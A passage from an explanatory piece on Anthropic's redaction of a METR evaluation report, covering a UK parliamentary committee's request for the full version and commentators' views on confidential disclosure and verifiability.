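Anthropic's concern for safety is also hard to separate from its commercial interests. In a letter of 4 December to a committee of the British Parliament, White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, said the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Both claims may be true, and a faster race between companies could be dangerous. But a company that cared only about its lead would also have reason to make the same redactions. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and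 called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

In the letter, Anthropic refused the committee's request for the full report. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but not for withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but wanted Congress to subpoena the complete version.

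Confidential disclosure would address Anthropic's concern about rivals, as long as nobody leaked the report. It would also add readers whose access, unlike METR's, doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. They would probably need expert help, though, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.
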